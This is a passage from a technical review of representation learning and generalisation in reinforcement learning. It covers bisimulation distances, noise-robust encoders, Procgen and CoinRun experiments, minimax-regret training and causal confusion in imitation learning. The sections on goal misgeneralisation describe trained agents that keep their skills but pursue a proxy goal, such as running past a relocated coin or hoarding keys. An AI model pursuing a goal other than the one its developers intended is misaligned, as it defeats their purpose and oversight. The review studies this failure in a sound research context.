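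In theory, the exact bisimulation distance ignores both random noise and moving backgrounds, which gives it one advantage over self-prediction. An encoder that copies the whole observation satisfies the conditions for an outcome-preserving grouping, since the finest grouping always does. Self-prediction still penalises this encoder for keeping random noise, because no model can predict the noise's next value. But it may penalise the encoder very little for keeping a video background, because each frame follows from the previous one.

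The other distance-based methods in the comparison change how they compute or store the distance:

- DBC-normed limits the length of the vectors, because bounded rewards also limit how far apart two situations can be.
- MICo replaces the Wasserstein distance with the distance between two next observations that actually occurred, so it needs no transition model.
- SimSR uses vectors of length 1 and measures the distance between them as 1 minus the cosine of their angle. It draws the next vectors from a transition model and includes a self-prediction loss.
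- RAP corrects the reward difference. When a policy acts at random, two sampled rewards can differ although the average rewards are equal, so RAP estimates this variation and subtracts it.

### Why policy-dependent distances can keep the noise

All five methods use distances that depend on the policy, and such distances don't always remove noise, even when the policy is optimal. Luo and colleagues show this with a case where two actions are equally good. For example, suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 now or wait one step and collect 1.11. With γ = 0.9, both options are worth 1, so an optimal policy could collect immediately in a red room and wait in a blue one. The rooms differ only in colour, but the distance between them is 1 + 0.9 × 1.11, or about 2. An encoder that reproduced this distance perfectly would have to represent the colour.

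Under DBC's definition, the distance between two observations that differ only in noise is zero if the policy ignores the noise. The method is meant to produce such a policy, but early in training the policy may still react to the noise. The distance can then preserve differences that the encoder should drop.

The MICo distance from an observation to itself can be above zero. If the next step brings a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and then ends the episode, two independent samples of that reward differ half the time, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the distance is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. MICo is guaranteed to remove noise only if both the policy and the transitions are deterministic.

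In practice, the learned distances have further sources of error. The distance is defined for the current policy, but the replay buffer contains steps from older ones, and the transition model is only approximate. SimSR also uses a cosine distance, which cannot exceed 2, although the theoretical maximum in these tasks is 100, 200 or 400, depending on how many times the simulator repeats each action. So if SimSR performs well, accurate distances are unlikely to be the reason.

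### How Luo and colleagues separated the effects

Earlier studies mostly trained with grayscale videos in the background, tested on new videos and reported only the return. A high return could come from the distance loss, another loss, the network's architecture or an easy background. Luo and colleagues therefore tested the five methods and DeepMDP alongside plain soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm they built all the others on. SAC trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their values, and has no extra loss for the encoder.

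| Input | Tasks | Noise settings | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body measurements plus random numbers | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Measurements and random numbers mixed together | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Images, same kind of noise in the test | 14 | 6 | 84 |
| Images, unseen backgrounds in the test | 14 | 4 | 56 |

Each method trained for about two million steps, with 12 random seeds per configuration for measurements and 5 for images. Returns range from 0 to 1,000.

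They also measured directly how much noise an encoder removes. For each observation, they created copies with the same task-relevant state but new noise, and measured the average distance, Pos, between the representations of the observation and its copies. Neg is the average distance to the representations of other observations drawn at random. The denoising factor is

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

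DF lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 if new noise doesn't move the representation, and 0.5 if new noise moves it a third as far as a random change of situation does.

A high score doesn't guarantee a useful representation. In the room with the door, an encoder that recorded only whether the agent was far away would score 1 because colour would never affect its output, but the policy could not tell when to push. The score also depends on which situations a policy visits, so comparing agents that behave differently can mislead.

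To avoid the second problem, Luo and colleagues added a separate encoder that has no influence on the agent's actions. An ordinary SAC agent collects the data, and only the loss under study trains the separate encoder. Each loss therefore trains its encoder on data collected in the same way, and its effects can't be attributed to the policy or the reinforcement learning loss.

### Results on familiar noise

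In most of the study, the test noise came from the same distribution as the training noise. SimSR had the best returns and denoising factors on most tasks with body measurements, and RAP had the best returns on most image tasks. SAC and DeepMDP also did well in both settings, while DBC was consistently the worst of the seven. In 2021, Tomar and colleagues had found that a simple baseline with reward and self-prediction beat DBC on image tasks.

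RAP's success is little evidence that learning distances helps. Its published settings, which Luo and colleagues reused, give the angle between two representations a weight of only 0.000001 in the distance, compared with 0.1 for MICo. Luo and colleagues remark that this almost disables the learning of distances.

Layer normalisation made a large difference. It rescales the numbers in a representation to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies a learned scale and offset. The image encoders already included it, but the encoders for body measurements did not. Luo and colleagues added it to these encoders on six tasks with 32 irrelevant numbers, each with a standard deviation of 8. The table gives the returns for the walker's running task and the averages over all six tasks, calculated from their results.

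| Method | Walker, without | Walker, with | Six tasks, without | Six tasks, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 635.3 | 534.5 | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 347.8 | 776.0 | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 23.9 | 342.9 | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | 628.9 | 759.8 | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 455.9 | 611.0 | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 649.4 | 661.6 | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 760.6 | 761.6 | 776 | 772 |

With self-prediction but no normalisation, DeepMDP did worse than SAC on average. Normalisation alone raised SAC's score by about 110 points. With both, DeepMDP roughly matched SimSR, which already used normalised vectors and self-prediction. When Luo and colleagues removed the self-prediction loss from a basic version of SimSR, its performance fell sharply.

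DBC uses the same two prediction losses as DeepMDP and adds a distance loss, so comparing them helps show the effect of the distance loss. With layer normalisation, DBC scored less than half as much as DeepMDP on both the walker task and the six-task average. However, the weight of the distance loss came from earlier work on images, so a smaller weight might have done less damage. The distance loss also makes updates slower. On images, a DBC update took 2.03 times as long as an SAC update, compared with 1.44 times for DeepMDP.

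These results support outcome-preserving groupings more than they might seem to. Learning such a grouping by matching distances did poorly, but self-prediction and reward prediction are also attempts to learn one, and they worked well once the representation was normalised.

### How hard the noise was

The backgrounds in the image tasks cover between 92.6% and 99.7% of the pixels. Even so, SAC and DeepMDP did almost as well with grayscale video backgrounds, the usual test in earlier papers, as with clean ones. A method that does well on this test may therefore have no special ability to ignore noise. Random noise in every background pixel was the hardest of the six settings, a result that surprised Luo and colleagues and that they do not explain.

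With body measurements as input, adding more random numbers or making them larger reduced average returns only moderately, though the averages include some complete failures. In one task, the agent has to swing up a pole and gets a reward only when the pole is nearly upright. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.2 to 8, SAC's return fell from 824 to 0, while SimSR's stayed near 840.

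The random numbers occupy their own input dimensions, so a network can ignore them by giving those dimensions zero weight. Luo and colleagues prevented this in 30 configurations by multiplying the whole input by a fixed random matrix, which makes every number the policy receives a mixture of measurements and noise. The matrix is invertible, so no information is lost, but the encoder has to separate the measurements from the noise. As the noise grew, every method lost much of its return, even with layer normalisation. DeepMDP and SimSR were the most robust.

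### The distance loss on its own

The separate encoder gave the clearest evidence against the distances. When Luo and colleagues trained it only with a distance loss, it removed some noise, but less than when they trained it only with self-prediction. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction made little difference. Layer normalisation increased the denoising factor greatly for self-prediction but only slightly for the distances. Training the encoder with both a distance loss and self-prediction generally removed no more noise than self-prediction alone.

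This evidence is limited by its narrow range. Luo and colleagues also ran the separate encoder on image tasks, but they base these conclusions on six tasks with body measurements and independent random noise, the kind that self-prediction penalises most. A predictable background would be a fairer test of the exact distance, because that is where it has a theoretical advantage. The study also used only one base algorithm and mostly locomotion tasks. Still, anyone who claims that distances help now has to show that they add something to normalisation and self-prediction.

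### Results on unseen backgrounds

Luo and colleagues tested unseen backgrounds separately, on 14 image tasks with still-image and video backgrounds, each in grayscale and in colour. They took the backgrounds from 10-second clips of people driving cars, using 817 clips for training and 90 others for testing.

All seven methods struggled when the background was a still image. Each of these runs used one image for training and different ones for testing. As in Zhang, Lyle and colleagues' running task, a model can't learn to ignore an input that never changes during training, even with a loss designed to remove noise.

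Videos gave the encoder much more variation. With grayscale videos, even SAC's returns were nearly as high on unseen clips as on familiar ones, and Luo and colleagues question whether a distance loss is needed in this setting. With colour videos, returns on unseen clips fell much further. SAC and DeepMDP remained competitive in both cases, so the distance losses had no clear advantage on unseen backgrounds either.

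These experiments cover only the mildest of the four kinds of change between training and test, in which an irrelevant input takes new values. The new clips also show the same type of scene as the training clips. No background in training predicted the right action, so there was no misleading correlation that could break at test time.

### A revised distance, tested without noise

*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), attributes the poor results of bisimulation methods to how they define the distance between states. The usual policy-dependent distance compares average rewards. If a policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability in each of two states, but through different actions, the difference in average reward is 0 and the distance may treat the states as equivalent. The revised distance draws an action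 for each state, then averages the differences between the resulting rewards. It also learns how to weight rewards and next states, while the usual distance fixes these weights in advance.

The first change may make it harder to remove noise. Suppose the policy ignores the colour of the walls and chooses with equal probability between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0. The old reward difference between a situation with red walls and the same situation with blue walls is 0. The revised difference is 0.5, because two independent draws earn different rewards half the time. The distance between observations that differ only in noise is therefore above zero, as it can be with MICo. This problem disappears if the policy and the transitions are deterministic.

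Zhang and colleagues put the revised distance into MICo and SimSR and added both to DrQ-v2, an algorithm that learns from randomly shifted copies of its training images. They tested the methods on nine Control Suite tasks with image inputs, using three seeds per task. The original MICo and SimSR each did worse than plain DrQ-v2 on seven of the nine tasks, which supports Luo and colleagues' doubts. With the revised distance, MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight tasks and SimSR on all nine. On the hard version of an arm-reaching task, the revision raised MICo's return from 307 to 963, while DrQ-v2 scored 572. The revised methods also outperformed the originals on three robot-arm tasks.

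None of these tasks had added noise or unseen backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their methods with normalised self-prediction or measure how much irrelevant information the encoders kept. They found a better extra loss for learning from clean images but didn't address the 2025 criticism about noise.

### A learned mask on the inputs

Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, dispense with extra losses altogether. They multiply each input variable xᵢ by a learned number between 0 and 1:

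masked input = sigmoid(θᵢ) × xᵢ

Each θᵢ starts at 0, so every variable starts at half its strength. The same mask applies in every situation, and the ordinary reinforcement learning loss trains it. An algorithm like SAC has separate losses for the network that picks actions and the network that estimates their values. Either loss can train the mask, but training a single mask with both produced returns near zero.

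The tests of the mask used 12 Control Suite tasks, three learning algorithms and ten seeds. The tasks included 40 useless variables of the two kinds Wang and colleagues had used for CBM, random ones and ones that depend on the agent's action. On average, agents with the mask earned returns close to those of an "oracle" that received only the relevant variables, while ordinary networks that received every variable did much worse. CBM came close to the mask on the cheetah and walker tasks but did much worse than it across all 12. A mask that could change with each observation did about as well as the fixed one with one algorithm and worse with another.

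Senapati and Hanna also proved that, in linear regression, useless inputs can slow gradient descent even with unlimited data. Part of the harm therefore comes from how networks learn, and would remain if there were enough data to identify every useless input.

For two of the algorithms, the test environment had newly drawn useless variables. Senapati and Hanna call this test in-distribution because the new variables come from the same distribution as those in training. But each training run used only one set, so the noise levels and the relation between actions and useless variables were new to the policy at test time. The test is therefore somewhat harder than a repeat of training, and its results combine two benefits of the mask, faster learning and less dependence on particular noise. For the third algorithm, PPO, they measured returns during training, so the improvement reflects learning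 alone.

This work supports the view of Luo and colleagues that a small change to the network can achieve much of what an elaborate loss is meant to achieve. Its main comparison includes neither DeepMDP nor any of the five distance-based methods, so it isn't a direct reply to them. The mask also works only if each irrelevant variable has its own place in the input. It could not undo mixing by a random matrix, and a fixed mask over pixels would fail once the body moved across the image.

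### Variational bisimulation

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, keep the aim of an outcome-preserving grouping but drop the distance. They start from Dreamer, a family of methods that learn a model of the world and train the policy inside it. Dreamer learns its internal state partly by reconstructing each image, so it has an incentive to store the background. Their method, VIBES, removes the reconstruction and maximises the average of

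Σ [ log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(sₜ | full history) + log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the internal state at step t. The first predictor, p, receives only the previous internal state and action. The second, q, which Freed and colleagues call the adversary, receives all past observations and actions as well. If q predicts better, the previous internal state lacked something useful for predicting the next one. True randomness hurts both predictors equally, so its effect cancels out. The last term rewards accurate predictions of the reward.

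Freed and colleagues prove that every perfect solution gives an outcome-preserving grouping, if such a solution is attainable and the data cover all histories and actions. A policy with a narrow range of behaviour does not supply such data. VIBES also adds a little random noise to its internal state, which rules out a perfect solution. Freed and colleagues prove that the objective still measures how much predictive information the internal state has lost in this case, apart from errors in the predictors.

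As Freed and colleagues acknowledge, these proofs don't imply that VIBES discards the background, because they would also hold for an internal state that kept everything. The pressure to discard information comes from the internal state's limited capacity, since the state is a vector of length 1 with added noise of standard deviation 0.01.

The main test was the Distracting Control Suite, where videos play in the background, the body changes colour and the camera moves. After 500,000 steps, Freed and colleagues measured returns on background videos that had not appeared in training. These are averages over six tasks, with 95% confidence intervals:

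| Method | Mean return on unseen videos |
|---|---|
| DBC | 68 ± 12 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 ± 10 |
| VIBES architecture, trained to reconstruct images | 417 ± 49 |
| HRSSM, the best earlier method | 599 ± 58 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 ± 27 |
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 |

Without the adversary, VIBES predicts rewards and its own next internal state, which has a fixed length. This is close to the combination of self-prediction and normalisation that Luo and colleagues favoured. Replacing reconstruction with this objective raised the mean return by 189 points, and adding the adversary raised it by another 95. The result supports Luo and colleagues' explanation, but the adversary further improved the mean on every task. Freed and colleagues suspect that the adversary helps most when the video or the moving camera partly hides the body.

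Of the three, this is the strongest answer to the 2025 criticism, because it includes hard noise, unseen backgrounds and a separate test of the new component. It doesn't restore the case for distances, since DBC again came last. The main comparison also leaves out DeepMDP with layer normalisation. It includes no returns on familiar videos, so we can't tell how much each method's performance dropped on new ones.

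VIBES also seems to merge situations that differ in more than noise. In a task where an arm reaches for a target, Freed and colleagues found the nearest neighbours of 20 internal states. Some neighbours showed the same arrangement of arm and target, rotated about the centre. The same torques have the same effects in both, so an outcome-preserving grouping may merge them. Merging them would be an error under Luo and colleagues' definition of perfect denoising, because the task-relevant states differ.

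In a second experiment, a robot arm lifted a cube or turned a tap in front of photographs of real rooms. Each episode used one of 88 scenes. VIBES scored 562 on the cube task and 757 on the tap task, while a DreamerV3 model with three times as many parameters scored 607 and 851. Neither difference was statistically significant. For each internal state, Freed and colleagues counted how many of its five nearest neighbours from other episodes came from the same scene. On the cube task, the share was 8% for VIBES and 41% for DreamerV3, compared with about 1% for an encoder that ignored the scene completely.

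DreamerV3 therefore stored much of the background and still performed at least as well. Its spare capacity may explain this, because a version with only 0.7 million parameters scored 435 on the cube and 105 on the tap.

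## Games with many training levels and misleading cues

In the control tasks with moving backgrounds, no background predicted the right action. Video games let experimenters test the harder case, in which an irrelevant cue does predict it. A program can generate thousands of levels of the same game, and the experimenter decides which features vary between levels and which always coincide with success. Most of these experiments change only what the network trains on and let it form its own abstraction.

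### Training levels and test levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they haven't trained on. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The program builds each level from a number called a seed, so experimenters can train an agent on one set of seeds and test it on others. The most common benchmarks at the time trained and tested agents on the same levels, so an agent could do well by memorising the right moves.

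Every agent trained for 256 million steps, however many levels it had. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, by a small image network and by a deeper one called IMPALA:

| Training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
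| 4,000 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

In CoinRun, IMPALA trained on 100 levels solved almost all of them but only two thirds of new ones. Training on 16,000 levels nearly closed this gap, but CoinRun is an easy case. In a game of random mazes, where the agent saw only its surroundings and needed memory, a gap of almost 12 percentage points remained after training on 16,000 levels.

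Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the design to 16 games, known together as Procgen. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, adding levels beyond some point also improved scores on the training levels. The researchers attribute this to skills learned on easy levels starting to help on hard ones.

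They also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, in which each success led to the next level. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Lyle attributes this memorisation partly to the early stages of training, when the values a network has to predict have little structure. Her remedy is distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the trained one.

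Training on many levels teaches a policy to cope with new layouts and scenery. But the training and test levels come from the same generator, so any pattern the generator builds into every level also appears in the test levels. In standard CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level.

### A scoreboard that tracks progress

Some cues track success within each level but not across levels. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found such cues in Sonic the Hedgehog. Their agents trained on 47 levels, earning reward for moving horizontally, and were then tested on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and score display in the corner, and clouds and textures in the background. The game is deterministic, so the timer shows how far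 a practised agent has got. The background scrolls backwards as the character advances, so it also tracks progress.

When Song and colleagues showed an agent only the scoreboard, it still reached the target training reward of 5,000. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for the small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA. The standard deviation between runs was 40. Hiding the scoreboard therefore helped, but rewards on new levels remained low, and the background could still mislead the agent.

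Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, and they describe it with a formula for what the agent observes in level θ:

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The function f renders the useful features of the state s in the same way in every level, g_θ renders decoration that depends on s differently in each level, and h combines the two into one image. Because the decoration is a function of s, it may reveal the whole state within one level. In an exogenous block MDP, by contrast, the noise changes independently of s.

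A small example shows why more levels can help. Suppose the state is a number s, the correct action is also s, and the agent observes (s, θs), where θ is 1 or −1 depending on the level. The policy outputs w₁s + w₂θs, where w₁ and w₂ are learned weights. If the only training level has θ = 1, any weights that add up to 1 give the correct action. Gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally and stops at 0.5 each. In a new level with θ = −1, the two terms then cancel and the action is always 0. Acting correctly in both levels requires w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 1, so training on both leaves only one solution, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which ignores the second input.

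Song and colleagues prove a more general version of the first half of this example. In a one-step linear control problem, gradient descent does not remove the policy's weight on the decoration, so the policy must do worse on new levels. In longer linear problems, they found that this gap in performance grew roughly as the square root of the number of decorative dimensions.

The choice of network also affects generalisation. In one test, Song and colleagues showed three image networks only the decoration, so that a network could succeed only by memorising levels. The small network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorise even 2. The order was reversed on new CoinRun levels, where the larger IMPALA did best and the small network did worst. Networks that are worse at memorising decoration therefore seem to have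 an advantage on new levels, even if they have more parameters.

### When the coin moves

In every standard CoinRun level, the coin is at the end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. A shortage of training levels is unlikely to explain this, since 16,000 had been enough to almost close the performance gap between training levels and ordinary new ones.

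Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible, as when the lookup table moved at random in a green room. Scores alone can't distinguish the two, so they compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under an arbitrary rule. In a grid world, this test gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost.

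An agent running to the right also picks up some coins by accident, so its collection rate can overstate its success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have gained the extra 3.63 percentage points by avoiding monsters and lava better.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. It is surprising that 2% was enough, because a policy that ignores the coin would then lose at most 2% of its training return, and less if it hits some moved coins by chance.

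*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that a similar remedy worked less well in a maze game. Agents trained with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese's position instead varied within a region around the corner during training, results on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

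Varied training levels help a policy learn what to ignore if, in some of them, following the cue and earning the reward require different actions. Variety alone doesn't teach this, since even a hundred thousand layouts include no such level if the coin is always at the end. Moving the coin in a few thousand levels provides many.

### How the relevant input gets lost

In CoinRun, the coin's redundancy during training matters more than the agent's failure to ignore the end wall. The rest of each training level reveals where the coin is, so a state description that omits the coin still predicts every reward correctly during training. Once the coin can be anywhere, the same description merges situations with different rewards. The level generator makes this necessary input redundant, whereas in policy confounding the agent's own habits do so.

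Langosco and colleagues checked what the networks had retained. PPO, their training algorithm, uses one network output to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate future reward. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers also made it possible to walk through the end wall. The agent did so in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

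The part of the network that chose actions had thus learned "move right", a rule that depends on neither the coin nor the wall. Covering the wall, as Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard, would probably not have stopped the agent from running past the coin, because the agent wasn't relying on a misleading image. Training needed to make the coin's position matter to the agent's choice of actions.

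In two other games, the agents used relevant objects, but in the wrong way. One agent had trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had been equally good cues in training, so either could have defined the goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes such choices easier to study by using mazes with goals and distractors in four shapes and three colours. If a distractor had the same colour as the goal, for example, only shape would distinguish them.

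The other game rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Some even tried to reach the pictures of keys they already held, which the game displays in the corner. The relevance of an input changed in this test, since spare keys are worth nothing and the agents had never had any in training.

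### Altering the images

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its observations. Each copy keeps the original's correct action or value, so the network learns that the alteration should make no difference. Randomly recolouring the walls trains it to ignore wall colour, and shifting the image trains it to ignore small changes in position. The designer in effect chooses an abstraction by hand, without writing an encoder for it.

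With 500 CoinRun training levels, Cobbe and colleagues improved results on new levels by using a version of Cutout, which covers several rectangles in each image with random colours. Batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals, and a penalty on large weights also helped. Combining all three methods was only slightly better than using one, and the researchers suspect that they address similar causes. Making the agent take random actions some of the time helped more than any of the three. This fits Suau and colleagues' finding that a wider range of paths can keep a policy from relying on its habits.

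These gains are all on new levels where the coin is still at the end. Random rectangles don't change where the coin is, so they don't train the agent to look for it.

Augmentation can also remove information that the task requires. Suppose an agent trains in red, blue and yellow rooms, and only the yellow ones are locked. Without augmentation, it can learn to push the door in red and blue rooms and turn the key in yellow ones. If the designer recolours the walls at random, some locked rooms look red and some unlocked ones look yellow, so the agent can no longer use colour to choose the right action. Random recolouring would be equally harmful if an agent had to collect yellow gems and leave red ones alone.

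In CoinRun, an agent needs to know its velocity to jump well, and in these experiments the game displayed the velocity as two small squares in the corner of the image. A random rectangle over those squares would hide the velocity or show a false one, though this may do little damage if it happens only occasionally. Masking a corner helped in Sonic, but a designer who always masked this one as decoration would remove an input the agent needs.

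### Limiting how much the policy knows

An information bottleneck requires no decision about which input to remove. The encoder turns each observation X into a noisy representation Z, and training maximises

return − β × I(X; Z)

Here I(X; Z) is the mutual information between the observation X and the representation Z, measured in bits, and β sets the penalty per bit. Encoding an input that doesn't improve the return only adds to the penalty. If rooms are red or blue with equal probability, independently of where the agent stands, encoding the colour adds one bit to I(X; Z) without improving the return, so an ideal bottleneck drops it.

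A weakness of the bottleneck is that it penalises information equally, whatever the source. Suppose the agent is at the door whenever the walls are blue and away from it whenever they are red. The agent needs only one piece of information to decide whether to push, and it can get this from its position or from the colour. The penalty is the same for both, so the bottleneck does not favour position, and colour may be easier for the network to read.

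In CoinRun, an information bottleneck could make generalisation worse. If the coin is always at the end of the level, encoding its position does not increase the agent's reward. If the coin is elsewhere in 2% of training levels, knowing its position raises the average reward by at most 0.2 out of 10, so a high enough penalty on information would lead the agent to discard the input it had learned to use from those few levels.

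Noise inside a network has a related effect because it makes each signal less reliable. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the performance gap between training levels and new ones. It worked best at a rate of 10% but helped less than the penalty on large weights. VIBES also limits capacity, through a noisy internal state, and it did well on unseen videos. Neither test broke a correlation between a cue and the reward.

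### Choosing levels on which the policy fails

If a few levels with moved coins help so much, a training method could search for them and use them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that perfectly pursues the misleading goal can do badly on the real one, as in a maze where the cheese is not in its usual corner.

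Their first theorem shows why rare distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training. A policy that always goes to the corner is optimal in all the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this one, though the theorem doesn't show that it will. With α = 0.01, the policy falls at most 0.01 short of the best in training, but could fall almost 1 short in a test made up of distinguishing levels.

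The alternative is to minimise the largest possible regret, which is the difference between the best return achievable in a level and the return the policy gets. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret for the policy to train on. Against a policy that runs to the corner, the adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which would raise the loss from 0.01 to nearly 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal on every mixture of the available levels. The bound is weaker if the policy cannot observe which level it is in.

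They compared this approach with ordinary training in three grid games. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first game and on a dish in the second, and the third was a version of the game with keys and chests. Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. Since 2% had made such a difference in CoinRun, the share needed seems to vary by game.

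The adversarial methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. One of them stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them. Another, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels. In the corner game, every adversarial method succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When a program calculated the best achievable return exactly, ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

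Real tasks rarely come with such a program. The practical substitute was to treat the highest return the agent had achieved in a level as the best possible. This failed in the key game, where distinguishing levels have few chests and an agent seldom does well by luck. The method therefore underestimated regret in the levels it needed, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

The adversary also needs access to distinguishing levels. When training has none, the adversary can help only if its edits can create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed this with a version of ACCEL that could make such edits. An adversary that could repaint rooms but not lock doors would never discover that yellow means locked. The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels, which may be hard to ensure because designers tend to overlook them.

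This work changes the advice that follows from CoinRun. Designers have to provide a range of levels wide enough to expose the misleading cue, but they don't have to guess which cue it will be.

### Abstraction when the goals change

The game experiments changed the levels and left the abstraction to the network. In *DSAP* (AAAI-26), Wang, Zhao and colleagues did the reverse. They study goal-conditioned learning, in which the agent receives a description of the goal as part of its input, and test it on goals from a different distribution. They focus on hidden factors, such as an object's shape, that affect both the current state and the goal. Such a factor can create a correlation between the two that no longer holds when the factor changes.

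DSAP learns a graph of which variables influence which others at the next step. The encoder passes its features through this graph, so that variables with no links to the action or to the other variables drop out, and the policy receives the graph as well. In the tests, a simulated robot arm had to lift a sphere after training with a cube, wipe a table with more friction, or stack blocks of new shapes and colours next to a block that could not move. These are average success rates in per cent over ten runs:

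| Method | Lift | Wipe | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAP | 94.6 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77.4 | 75.6 | 81.3 |
| DSAP without the abstraction | 69.6 | 71.8 | 58.3 |
| CBM | 81.5 | 69.9 | 65.8 |
| DBC | 61.2 | 51.7 | 42.8 |

Removing the abstraction lowered success rates by 25 to 32 points. This tests abstraction more directly than any of the game experiments, because the rest of the method stayed the same. But the rates cover only the changed conditions, so they combine two possible benefits, learning the original task better and losing less performance when it changes. The tests also alter things that matter to the robot, since a sphere is harder to grip than a cube and friction affects every stroke. DSAP also needs a list of separate variables, which a game image does not provide.

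In Stack, the wrong graph still gave 23 of the 32 points that the abstraction added, so most of the improvement there can't be due to correct knowledge of which variables matter. The extra structure in the network may itself make learning easier. In Lift and Wipe, the wrong graph gave much less of the benefit, so the improvement in those tasks seems to have come mainly from knowing the right variables.

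## Robot policies that follow the wrong visual cue

Robots often learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. In imitation learning, a person guides the robot through a task many times, and a network learns to predict the person's action from what the robot observed at that moment. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that usually learns this way. It receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and outputs movements for the robot. Developers build it on a vision-language model already trained on large collections of images and text, in the hope that the robot will understand instructions and objects that the demonstrations don't cover.

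A network can lower its training error by using any input that predicts the demonstrator's next action, even one the demonstrator ignored. Training includes no reward signal that could show the network has learned the wrong task.

### More inputs and worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses driving to illustrate the problem. A network learns to drive from recordings that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking so well that the network may learn to brake only when it is on. A network that learns this rule won't brake when it drives the car, because the light stays off until the brakes are applied. A network trained without the dashboard in view drives better, despite having less information, because it has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

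Testing the network on more recordings doesn't expose the mistake, because a person is still operating the brake in them. De Haan and colleagues showed this by adding the previous action to the input in several control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, they drew a number for the previous action in a corner of the image. Networks given the number predicted the actions in unseen demonstrations better than networks without it, but earned less reward when they played.

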